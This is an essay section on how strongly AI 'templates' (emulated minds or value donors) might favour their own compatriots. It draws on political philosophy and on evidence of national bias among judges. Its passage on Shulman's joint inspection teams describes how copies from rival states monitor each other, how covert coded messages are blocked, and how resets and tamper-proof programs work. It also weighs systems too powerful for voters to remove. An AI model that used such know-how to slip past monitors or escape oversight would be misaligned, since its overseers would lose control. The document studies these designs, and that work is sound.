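In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum (1994) argues that people owe their first allegiance to humanity, on the grounds that anyone might have been born in any country, so nationality cannot make one person matter more than another. Americans who believe that all people are created equal already accept this, she argues, and have no principled reason to apply it only within their borders. She asks why they should treat people from China as their fellows when those people live in the United States but not when they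 live in China. She also thinks national loyalty can set compatriots against each other, because someone who puts being Indian before being human has no good answer to a neighbour who puts being Hindu before being Indian.

One objection is that birth also determines who a child's parents are, and hardly anyone concludes that parents should care equally about all children. Nussbaum agrees that people may give special care to their own families and countries. She argues that children do better when particular adults look after them, and that politics goes badly if everyone feels equally responsible for everyone. Parents may therefore do more for their own children without thinking them more important than others. This reasoning justifies much ordinary patriotism, but only as long as special care for compatriots is good for people in general.

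*Patriotism for Cosmopolitans*, a reply to Nussbaum in Boston Review, treats cosmopolitanism as a moral principle and patriotism as a matter of how people see themselves. On this view, a template could feel thoroughly Indian and still have a w of 1.

### Dividing up a duty owed to everyone

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, develops a similar idea into a theory of what states owe their citizens. He starts by pointing out that states must, in some ways, treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under international law as he describes it, a state may conscript its citizens even if they live abroad, but it generally may not conscript foreigners even if they live in the country. It may also dam a river to the disadvantage of its own citizens downstream, but not to the disadvantage of foreigners across the border.

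These rules would make sense if countries were clubs for mutual benefit, since a club should not make outsiders bear its burdens. But such a club would give full membership to foreign workers who contribute for decades, which countries often refuse to do. It would also expel people with severe disabilities who will always need more than they can contribute, and countries rightly refuse to do that.

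Goodin therefore proposes that everyone has the same duties to everyone else, and that people can fulfil many of these duties better by dividing them up. Hospital patients do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor spends a few minutes with every patient. Similarly, each state takes charge of its own citizens, and it may put them first because other people have states of their own.

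David Miller, who defends national ties, objects that this arrangement makes poor people responsible for the poor and rich people responsible for the rich. Goodin answers that the fault lies in how the work has been divided, and that states without enough resources should get help or new borders. Patriots may also object that the theory leaves out their love of their country. Goodin accepts that on his view compatriots are "not so very special after all", and thinks that in the world as it is, putting them first is often wrong.

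The theory also suggests that people's behaviour does not always show how much they care about foreigners. Suppose a Norwegian official can do 10 units of good an hour in Norway, where she knows the language and the law, but only 3 in Kenya. Even with a w of 1, she will spend her time on Norwegians, and so will a colleague with a w of 0.3. If each became the template for a system that could do 10,000 units an hour in either country, her copy would help people wherever the need was greatest, while her colleague's would still favour Norway.

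A very powerful template would undermine the division of labour that justifies partiality, in which each state protects its own citizens. If a Norwegian system could defeat Kenya's army and outcompete all its businesses, the Kenyan government could no longer protect Kenyans from it. Goodin argues that people without an able protector, such as refugees, become the responsibility of all states together, and that no state may press its own citizens' claims strongly at their expense. So although his theory allows a Norwegian minister to put Norwegians first, it would forbid a Norwegian superintelligence to do so unless other countries had comparably strong systems.

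### Learning morality from a country

MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, sets out the strongest case against judging people impartially, though he does not finally endorse it. It has three premises:

1. People learn moral rules only in the form that their own community gives them.
2. The rules are worth following because of the shared life they make possible, and people can enjoy that life only in a particular place among particular people.
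3. Morality is hard, and most people keep to it only because those around them expect it and help them when they weaken.

If all three are true, people who give up loyalty to their community lose much of what keeps them moral, so patriotism is a central virtue.

One gap in the argument is that the community need not be a country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), Stephen Nathanson objects that people might learn their morality from a family, a town or a religion, and would then owe their main loyalty to that.

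MacIntyre takes more seriously the objection that a patriot must put something beyond criticism. He replies that patriots can criticise the government and need only exempt the nation, understood as a project that links its past to its future. Adam von Trott, a German patriot, joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis executed him in 1944. But he wanted to save the German state, so he worked inside it and unavoidably strengthened the Nazi cause while plotting against it. MacIntyre concedes that a patriot may have to support something bad for humanity, and that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger".

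He makes a similar charge against impartial morality, which he thinks can dissolve the ties that hold a society together. He argues that a country needs soldiers who will fight without first judging, from a neutral standpoint, whether it is in the right, and that it would have no defenders if everyone became impartial.

MacIntyre's premises fit an emulation poorly. It would satisfy the first, since it would remember growing up in one country, but it would satisfy the second only if it could still share in that country's life. The third is a reason to worry about emulations, since one that lives mostly among its own copies can be corrected only by minds with the same blind spots. On MacIntyre's account, it would tend to lose its moral standards, however patriotic the template was at the time of the scan. His point about soldiers is stronger, but it concerns a country's basic security, which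 a system that no other country can threaten can protect without unquestioning loyalty.

### Loyalty within limits

Most patriots probably want something milder than the loyalty MacIntyre describes. Nathanson defends what he calls moderate patriotism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the Ten Commandments. Most of the commandments apply to everyone alike, but one tells people to honour their own father and mother. A moderate patriot likewise gives compatriots special concern, but promotes their interests only by acceptable means. Concern for foreigners can outweigh concern for compatriots if enough is at stake, and the patriot stops supporting the country if it behaves badly enough. Marcia Baron, who holds a similar view, adds that if Americans may put American interests first in some matter, Cubans may put Cuban interests first too.

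MacIntyre thinks moderate patriotism fails when it matters most. If two communities need the same land or fuel to survive, an impartial judge would count every person equally, while a patriot would fight for their own side. He thinks someone who accepts the judge's decision is hardly a patriot. A defender of moderate patriotism can answer that few conflicts are about survival. A government that builds schools at home with its own taxes favours its citizens a great deal without taking anything from foreigners.

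Even if this answer succeeds, it may show only that moderate patriotism is permissible. Some critics say that Nathanson and Baron have not shown that it is a duty or a virtue. This matters for the choice of a template because an impartial template is defective if partiality is a duty, but if partiality is only permissible, a government could choose an impartial one without going wrong.

Baron's condition also gives foreigners little protection when power is very unequal. Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis Nationalism*, discuss the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines, when rich countries with 14 percent of the world's population had secured 53 percent of the most promising doses. Poor countries were equally free to put their own citizens first, but that freedom did little for them because they could not buy enough vaccine. Beaton and colleagues conclude that partiality is hard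 to justify if it denies other countries an equivalent chance to obtain what their people need to live. A template that controlled most of the world's resources would deny other countries that chance for nearly everything their people need.

The limits on favouring compatriots also depend on whether a template would kill foreigners or let them die. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, notes that most people think a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers' children, but may not kill a stranger's child and use its organs to save two of their own. He thinks the limits on favouring compatriots are stricter still, because nationality is a weaker tie than parenthood. The partiality weight cannot distinguish killing from letting die. A template with a w of 0.4 counts two foreign deaths as 0.8 of a compatriot's, so it would kill two foreigners to save one compatriot as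 readily as it would leave them to die. On McMahan's view, killing them would be wrong even if saving the compatriot instead of them were acceptable.

*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (Davis, 2021) also argues that partiality towards compatriots has a restricted scope. A template with such limits could favour compatriots when funding schools but be impartial when deciding whom to bomb. But great power would blur the line between harming people and failing to help them. If a template controlled every farm, refusing to feed foreigners would be much closer to starving them than to declining to give to charity.

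McMahan hopes that nations can become more like modern families. Some aristocratic families once held territory, boasted of mythical ancestors and tried to expand at others' expense, whereas most families today are intensely loyal without despising other families. One likely reason for the change is that states became strong enough to punish feuding families. A template more powerful than any state would have no such restraint.

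### Flattering beliefs about one's country

Simon Keller thinks patriotism is a fault even in someone who never harms a foreigner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that patriots believe they have good evidence that their country has admirable qualities. But they are not loyal because of those qualities, since they would not switch to a neighbouring country that had more of them. Their loyalty comes first and gives them a motive to think well of their country whatever the evidence. They cannot admit this motive and remain patriots, so they hide it from themselves, which Keller calls bad faith.

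Some patriots can reply that they have no such illusions. A woman may love her country simply because it is her home, as people love relatives whose faults they know. She may also love it for what it could become, and work to improve it. Keller's argument is persuasive about someone who needs to believe their country is good, but much less so about her.

A template's flattering beliefs about its country could be as dangerous as a low w. Suppose a template with a w of 0.6 is deciding whether to start a war that would kill 100,000 foreigners and save 20,000 compatriots. With accurate beliefs it refuses, but if it is sure its country fights cleanly and so expects only 10,000 foreign deaths, it attacks. Its mistake has the same effect as reducing its w to 0.06.

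Emulation would make this kind of bad faith easier to detect. Researchers could show one copy the evidence about a bombing by its own country, and show another copy the same evidence with the countries' names swapped. If the copies judged the act differently, they would be reasoning as Keller describes. The test would work only with events the template did not already know about.

### Why compatriots might have a special claim

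Miller starts from the fact that many people regard their nationality as part of who they are and think it brings duties, much as being a sister or a colleague does. He argues that these duties can be real even if no one has derived them from a principle about all human beings. Shared national feeling also makes it easier for strangers to trust one another and to pay for each other's schools and pensions.

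Critics object that much national history is myth. Miller replies that a false belief about the past need not discredit the ties it supports, if those ties are valuable. Goodin objects that Miller has not shown why people should have national feelings or why they should not extend them to the whole world. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who designs a template, because respecting feelings that citizens already have may be a good reason not to suppress them, but it is a weak reason to build them into a new and powerful agent.

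Hurka argues that partiality is appropriate between people who share a history of doing good or suffering together, as long-married couples do. Compatriots can have such a history if they built a health service or survived an occupation together. Each citizen's part in this is tiny compared with a spouse's part in a marriage, but Hurka thinks the size of the benefits partly makes up for this, since a health service helps millions of people. But shared histories also cross borders. The Polish pilots who defended Britain in 1940 shared a history with the British that most Poles did not.

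McMahan doubts that a shared identity can justify much partiality. Psychologists have found that people will favour others merely because an experimenter says they all overestimate the number of dots on a screen, so people can evidently feel close to a group when membership means nothing. McMahan bases duties to compatriots on reciprocity, because compatriots cooperate with one another, and on gratitude to the nation that gave them their language, culture and much else.

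Gratitude is also a difficult basis for national loyalty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people owe it only for benefits that others gave freely and for the recipient's own good. Citizens pay for many of their benefits through taxes, and most compatriots do not obey the law or go to work out of kindness to them. Reciprocity avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Richard Dagger argues from reciprocity that people who take part in the same political enterprise owe one another priority. But a citizen who pays taxes and obeys the law may already have done their fair share, and fairness would then require no further devotion.

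### Whether an emulation still has compatriots

Suppose Norway educated a scientist and later scanned her brain. Her emulation would remember the schools and feel the same gratitude. If it counts as the same person, it presumably owes whatever she owed. But copying her should not multiply the debt, so Norway could not claim a thousand times as much from a thousand copies. If Norway ran the copies without paying them, it might soon owe them more than they owed it. Gratitude is also a poor reason to harm others. A graduate who feels indebted to her university may leave it all her money, but her gratitude would not justify robbing another university to help it.

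Reciprocity depends on who is cooperating now. The emulation would rely on whoever supplied its electricity, chips and repairs, and some of them would be foreigners. If it ran most of the world economy, it would be cooperating with people everywhere, and by Dagger's reasoning it might owe something to all of them.

Andrew Mason bases special duties on the value of citizenship, by which he means a relationship between equals who can all help to shape their country's laws. An emulation that had no vote, or that could overrule every voter, would not have this relationship with citizens.

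After the scan, the scientist's emulation would still share a history with other Norwegians, but only for a time. If she was born in 2010, almost all the Norwegians of her generation would be dead by 2150. The emulation might have built a new history with their grandchildren by living alongside them. But if its owners kept resetting it to a saved state, it would remember nothing it had done with any living Norwegian.

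The case for allowing national partiality is weaker still in a value donor. McMahan describes reasons for partiality as belonging only to the people in the relationship. A father has a reason to favour his daughter, but a stranger who learns to imitate the father's opinions does not acquire that reason. Similarly, a system trained on a Norwegian's values has no Norwegian schooling or childhood to be grateful for. It would therefore copy the donor's favouritism without the relationships that made it acceptable.

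Engineers could still give such a system a duty to Norwegians, much as a court can appoint a guardian who is not related to the child. The duty would then come from the authority of whoever assigned it, and in a democracy that authority belongs to the citizens.

### Citizens who pay and foreigners who must obey

Citizens have a strong claim to a system that serves them. Their taxes pay for a state-led project, and they may be the first to suffer if it fails or provokes an attack. Their government is also supposed to act on their behalf. *In defense of a reasonable patriotism* (Galston, 2018) argues that democratic politics can happen only in separate political communities. If so, a government that spent its citizens' money as though it belonged equally to everyone in the world could weaken the only kind of democracy available.

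Citizens of a rich country would also have good reason to fear an impartial template. If a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, a template with a w of 1 might give away most of the country's wealth. Voters could remove a politician who tried this, but they might be unable to remove a system stronger than their government. The template's partiality might then be their only protection, which seems the best democratic reason for wanting a partial template.

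But an agent can serve people without thinking they matter more than others. A defence lawyer works only for the client but may believe the victim's welfare is just as important. An impartial template could accept a duty to serve Norwegians in the same way. Goodin notes that lawyers are entitled to press their clients' cases as hard as they can only if everyone has a lawyer. When the other side has no lawyer, an impartial lawyer has a reason to hold back, while one who cares only about the client does not. An impartial template with a clear duty to its citizens might therefore give them much of what they can fairly demand, although they would have to trust it to keep to its role.

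Paying for something does not give the buyer a right to harm others with it. A town that builds a dam may use the electricity, but it may not flood a village across the border. Norwegian taxpayers could claim the first share of what their system produces without claiming any power over Kenyans. They also would not be the only contributors, because AI companies train their systems on text from people all over the world.

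Foreigners who had to live under the system could appeal to the same democratic principle as citizens. Beaton and colleagues describe a common argument that a state owes its own people special concern because it forces them to obey its laws. On this argument, foreigners do not have the same claim because no authority has lawful power over the whole world. A template that could enforce its decisions everywhere would remove much of this difference. It would seem to need more justification to Kenyans than to Norwegians, because its power over foreigners would not be lawful.

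Norwegians might object that an equal vote for everyone would give them less than a tenth of a percent of the votes on a system they had paid for. Foreigners could reasonably ask for less than an equal vote. They could leave Norway's schools and pensions to the Norwegians and insist only that the system not rule anyone outside Norway without their consent.

An impartial template would not automatically meet this demand. Goodin says his theory would allow a poor country to become a colony of a rich one only if the colony's people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really served them, and he doubts that both conditions would hold. John Stuart Mill believed that everyone's happiness counts equally, yet he worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended its rule over India. Indians who wanted to govern themselves would have had the same complaint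 against him however fairly he weighed their happiness.

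## Choosing templates from more than one country

People who have to live under another country's system might trust it more if some of the minds in it came from abroad. In 2018, Feygin and colleagues recommended a worldwide call for volunteers in every kind of media, with help for applicants who cannot read. They also recommended that the project, if it had the means, upload several people from different ethnic and cultural backgrounds in the first round.

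They think people will accept an emulation more easily if it speaks like them and knows their traditions, and that the people scanned will cope better if others are going through the same thing. Fairness between nations is not among their main reasons. They bar staff and relatives because staff might feel pressure to volunteer and could not judge a colleague objectively. The Human Genome Project excluded its own laboratory staff as DNA donors for a similar reason.

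Their preferred candidates score high on universalism and benevolence, two of the ten types of value that the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi describe, and care less about power and tradition. Universalism includes concern for the welfare of all people, so it is close to having a high w. Benevolence, as Schwartz and Bardi define it, is concern for people one meets often, and a fierce nationalist can score high on it. A project that added the two scores could pick someone who is kind to their neighbours but indifferent to foreigners. Ranking candidates on universalism alone would be safer for foreigners.

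Feygin and colleagues also want the first upload to know AI research well, and would ideally upload a team of AI safety researchers at once to develop safeguards. This is in tension with the worldwide search, because AI safety researchers are concentrated in a few countries. Many of them also know each other, so barring staff and relatives might rule out a good part of an already small pool.

Even according to the proposal, a much less diverse group will probably do the work. If that group is a state-led project, it has little need to look abroad, even for an impartial template, because people differ so much within any large country. A leading state could therefore adopt the values test and still reject foreign candidates. It might accept a few if it wanted other countries to welcome its emulations, for example as doctors or teachers.

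### What five templates would achieve

Take five templates from five countries, with equal influence and a w of 0.5 each. If Brazil is one of the five, a Brazilian gets a weight of 1 from the Brazilian template and 0.5 from each of the other four:

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.6$$

A Kenyan, whose country has no template, gets 0.5 from all five. The Kenyan therefore counts for five sixths as much as the Brazilian, compared with half as much under a single Brazilian template. With $n$ templates, the weight of a person from an unrepresented country, relative to someone from a represented one, is

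$$\frac{nw}{1 + (n-1)w}$$

| Number of templates | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Using more templates helps a good deal if each is fairly generous to foreigners, but hardly at all if each strongly favors its own compatriots. For a Kenyan, one template with a w of 0.9 is better than five with a w of 0.5.

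Countries without a template still lose. Even if the five templates came from the five most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan), more than half of humanity would live in countries without one. If the templates' values are linear in wealth, a system that maximises the average would give all the wealth to the people with a weight of 0.6 and none to those with 0.5. Five countries would be favoured instead of one, and everyone else would get as little as before.

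The calculation also assumes that every template treats all foreigners alike. If the American and Chinese templates gave each other's compatriots no weight, which is plausible in a race between their countries, the average for an American would be $(1 + 0 + 3 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.5$, no better than for a Kenyan, even though one of the templates is American.

### Bargaining and deadlock

Averaging makes sense for value donors, because engineers could combine the donors' values and train one system on the result. Emulations might insist on voting instead, and they could then make deals with each other.

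Suppose each of the five templates has a project that would bring its own country 10 units of welfare and cost the unrepresented countries 11. The Brazilian template values its project at $10 - 0.5 \times 11 = 4.5$ and votes for it. The others value it at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 11 = -0.5$ and vote against it. Each project fails four votes to one. But if the templates combine all five projects into one package, each template counts 10 for its own country, 20 for the other four and −27.5 for the unrepresented countries, a total of 2.5. The package passes unanimously, although the world loses 5 units overall and the unrepresented countries lose 55.

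Majority voting allows worse deals. Three templates could outvote the other two and pass a package of their own three projects even if outsiders lost 13 from each project, because each of the three would value the package at $20 - 19.5 = 0.5$.

Figure skating judges seem to make deals of this kind. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014) reports that skaters with a compatriot on the panel get higher scores from that judge and from the other judges. Most of the benefit comes from the other judges, which he takes as evidence of vote trading. In ski jumping, by contrast, he found that the other four judges lower their scores very slightly, just enough to cancel the compatriot's generosity. So a panel of biased people can correct its members' biases or exchange favours, and the number of nationalities on it does not determine which.

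Giving each template a veto would stop three from overruling two, but it would not prevent the unanimous package. It would also risk deadlock, which is welcome if it prevents a bombing but dangerous if it delays the response to a pandemic. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states, who would have had to agree before acting. He later told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Western governments thought the plan would paralyse the UN, and the proposal failed. A state ahead in an AI race would object to vetoes for the same reason, and more strongly, because a system that needs five templates to agree before it acts could lose to a rival's system that doesn't.

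Deadlock also favours whoever needs an agreement least. Suppose an American and a Brazilian template must divide 100 units between their countries, and neither cares about the other's country. If the talks fail, the United States can still get 40 because the data centres are on its soil, while Brazil gets nothing. If they split the remaining 60 equally, the United States ends up with 70 and Brazil with 30, even though each template had one vote.

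### Officials and judges who are supposed to be impartial

Many international bodies already hire people from different countries and tell them to serve everyone. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. This rule covers obedience but not partiality, so an official with a w of 0.3 could follow it for a whole career and still favour their own country.

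The European Union has a similar rule for its Commissioners, with one coming from each member state. Yet according to *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018), providing the Commissioner for Agriculture raises a country's share of the EU budget by one percentage point, or about €850 million a year. The countries that got the post had not been following a different trend beforehand, so the Commissioner probably caused the rise.

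That Commissioner had 27 colleagues from 27 other countries, so diversity alone did not prevent the favouritism. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, agriculture was the only post with sole responsibility for a specific fund, which likely explains the favouritism. If five templates each ran a ministry, each might behave within it as a single template would. For the averaging to work, they would probably have to decide important matters together, which brings back the problems of bargaining.

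The evidence from the International Court of Justice is starker. The court has 15 permanent judges from 15 countries, and a state that has no compatriot among them may appoint a judge for its own case. All judges, including these appointees, must be impartial. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) covers 18 cases decided between 2005 and 2016. Judges voted for their home or appointing state 88 percent of the time when it had brought the case and 89 percent when it was the defendant, while the other judges split almost evenly. Only four judges voted against the state that had appointed them, each time in a unanimous decision. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) had already found strong favouritism in the court's earlier cases.

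This should not all be attributed to nationality. States had appointed 33 of the 35 judges specially for the case, and such judges need not be nationals of the state that appoints them. Ukraine, for example, appointed a Frenchman, Jean-Pierre Cot. A government naturally picks a lawyer who is likely to agree with it. Similarly, if every member of a coalition appointed a template, a government could appoint a foreigner who shared its views and call the choice impartial.

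Ma and Guo cite an older study covering 1922 to 1967. It found that about 91 percent of specially appointed judges sided with the state that had appointed them, compared with about 70 percent of permanent judges whose own country was a party. Permanent judges need votes from many states to get their seats. Selection by many states therefore seems to reduce favouritism without removing it, though the two groups also heard different cases.

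Judges from third countries are not entirely neutral either. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, found that judges in divided cases split along lines similar to their home states' votes in the UN General Assembly. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges also favoured states about as rich as their own, but Ma and Guo did not find this in the later cases.

The court deals with this by letting both sides have a judge, so that the two biases cancel. This would help in a dispute between Brazil and India if both had templates, but not in one between Brazil and Kenya if Kenya had none. Lord Phillimore, who helped draft the rule for the court's predecessor in 1920, also favored it because national judges could explain their legal systems to the rest. Similarly, even an impartial template might misjudge what Kenyans want, and a Kenyan colleague could correct it.

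### Who picks the judges

Sport gives a cleaner test because several judges score the same performance. Lev Akabas of the sports business outlet Sportico found that 30 of the 36 judges in figure skating's short programmes at the 2026 Winter Olympics favoured their compatriots. A compatriot's score was 1.93 points higher on average, and 3.34 points higher in the long programme. BuzzFeed News had found an advantage of 3.4 points across more than 1,600 performances in 2016 and 2017. AP reported that the French judge in the 2026 ice dance put the French couple nearly eight points ahead of the Americans. The Americans would have won gold without her scores, but the skating union stood by the result.

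Some of this could be honest taste, since a judge and a skater who trained in the same country may admire the same style. A template could be similarly partial, sincerely believing that everyone would be happier living as people do in the template's own country.

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018), however, found no national bias in trampoline or acrobatics. The bias was worst in men's artistic gymnastics, where judges typically over-scored compatriots by half an ordinary judging error. Judges in all disciplines were fair to their compatriots' direct rivals, much as people in the cooperation experiments favoured compatriots without trying to hurt foreigners. In artistic gymnastics, the bias changed the medals in only one final. The sport's federation keeps judges out of finals involving their compatriots where it can, and it discards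 the highest and lowest marks.

Much seems to depend on who chooses. Ski jumping's international federation selects its Olympic judges, and Zitzewitz found that it picks the least biased ones. Figure skating left the choice to national federations, which picked the most biased. Judges adapt to how they are chosen. Ski jumping judges are less nationalistic in minor contests, apparently to protect their chance of an Olympic place, while skating judges are more nationalistic in them. Secrecy also increased bias, which rose by about 20 percent when the skating union stopped revealing which judge gave which score.

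If templates are anything like judges, an international body would choose more impartial ones than a government would, and it should publish how each of them votes. Great powers have accepted a similar arrangement for the UN Secretary-General. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, and none of the nine people who have held the post came from those countries. But the Secretary-General commands no army, while a state ahead in an AI race would be letting an international body choose a mind that might run its army. It would probably refuse unless it was very afraid of what its rivals would do otherwise. It would find published votes easier to accept, at least on matters that were not secret.

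### Leaving out the extreme votes

Panels can also limit bias by ignoring the highest and lowest scores. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied freestyle skiing's halfpipe event, which introduced this rule in the 2018/19 season. Before then, the event averaged all five judges' scores. Afterwards, it usually had six judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Across 29,383 scores, judges had been giving compatriots an extra 0.365 points out of 100. Under the new rule, the bonus was 0.125, too small to distinguish from zero.

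These figures include the scores discarded under the rule, so the judges themselves seem to have become fairer. Over the whole sample the fall could be due to chance, but in the men's finals, where the bonus dropped from 0.64 to 0.11, it probably was not. A year later the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between scores, which may explain some of the fall.

The five templates give a Brazilian weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Without the highest and lowest, the average is 0.5, the same as for a Kenyan. The bias disappears as long as no country has more than one template and all templates have the same w.

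But collusion can bring national favoritism back. If the Brazilian and Indian templates agree to give each other's compatriots full weight, each country's trimmed average rises to $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.67$. If all five templates make the same agreement, people in their countries get 1 and everyone else still gets 0.5, which is as unequal as the result from a single template. Zitzewitz warned in an earlier paper, *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), that dropping too many extreme scores wastes information and may make vote trading easier.

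A leading state has little reason to like this rule, because if the rule works, the state's own template gives its citizens no advantage over anyone else. The rule also stops a rival's template from favouring the rival, so the state might still agree to it if it cared more about that.

### Inspectors copied from both sides

Shulman describes joint inspection teams that would let each state keep its own loyal template. He imagines two states that distrust each other but want a treaty restricting dangerous technology. Each staffs its government with copies of one person. Both states need to believe the treaty's inspectors, so they form teams that include copies from each.

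The inspectors run inside a program that protects them from tampering, and anyone can read its source code. They all examine the same sensor feeds. Each has an independent way to warn the outside world, so one side's copies cannot silence the other's. Their messages must be public and too short to hide a coded message. The countries also regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version, so they cannot carry military secrets home.

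National partiality is useful because an American government can trust copies of an American template not to cover up Chinese cheating. An impartial inspector might keep quiet about a violation it thought was good for the world. But a loyal inspector might also raise a false alarm to embarrass the other side, so its warnings would need evidence that others can check.

But resetting could also stop the inspectors from noticing a secret project that only becomes visible over several weeks. They could keep a written log, but the log would contain the secrets the reset was meant to erase. Publishing the program's source code also does not prove that a particular data centre is running it.

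This is probably the easiest option for a leading state to accept, since the state keeps its template and its control of the system. It does give up secrecy and the freedom to act as it chooses. Shulman notes that a large enough lead could let one power disarm the others, and a government that expected such a lead might prefer to wait for it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would give up its bombs only once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the talks failed.

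States have accepted mixed teams when the stakes were lower. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory with people from both sides on board. The United States left in 2020, after accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left in 2021.

Joint teams protect only the states whose copies serve on them. Two powers could inspect each other honestly while following a treaty that divided the rest of the world between them. Shulman suggests that many groups of copies could join the arrangement, but a country without emulations would have no inspectors to send.

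### When a leading state would share control

The five-template example can also show when a government would rather go it alone. Assume that the American government cares only about how much weight the winning system gives to Americans. That weight is 1 under an American template, 0.5 under a rival's and 0.6 under the shared arrangement. If $p$ is the chance that the United States wins the race, it should refuse to share when

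$$p + (1 - p) \times 0.5 > 0.6, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.2$$

Any state with more than a one-in-five chance of winning would refuse a one-fifth share of the influence. This holds for any w below 1, as long as w is the same for all the templates.

Fear of disaster could persuade even the likely winner to share. If sharing removed the risk of a war or an accident that left everyone with nothing, an American government with an 80 percent chance of winning the race would share once it put that risk above one third. If all the templates had a w of 0.1, the risk would have to be above about two thirds, because losing influence to such templates would be much worse for it. Sharing is therefore hardest to agree on when the templates are most partial, which is also when foreigners need it most.

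The leader could also demand more than an equal share of influence. If there were no risk of disaster, it should accept any share larger than its chance of winning alone. If every country bargained like this, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning would ask for about 60 percent of the influence, and a state with no chance would get none. A few small countries could still ask for a template because the project needs something they have. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Kenya controls nothing comparable, so Kenyans would have to depend on templates that other countries had chosen.
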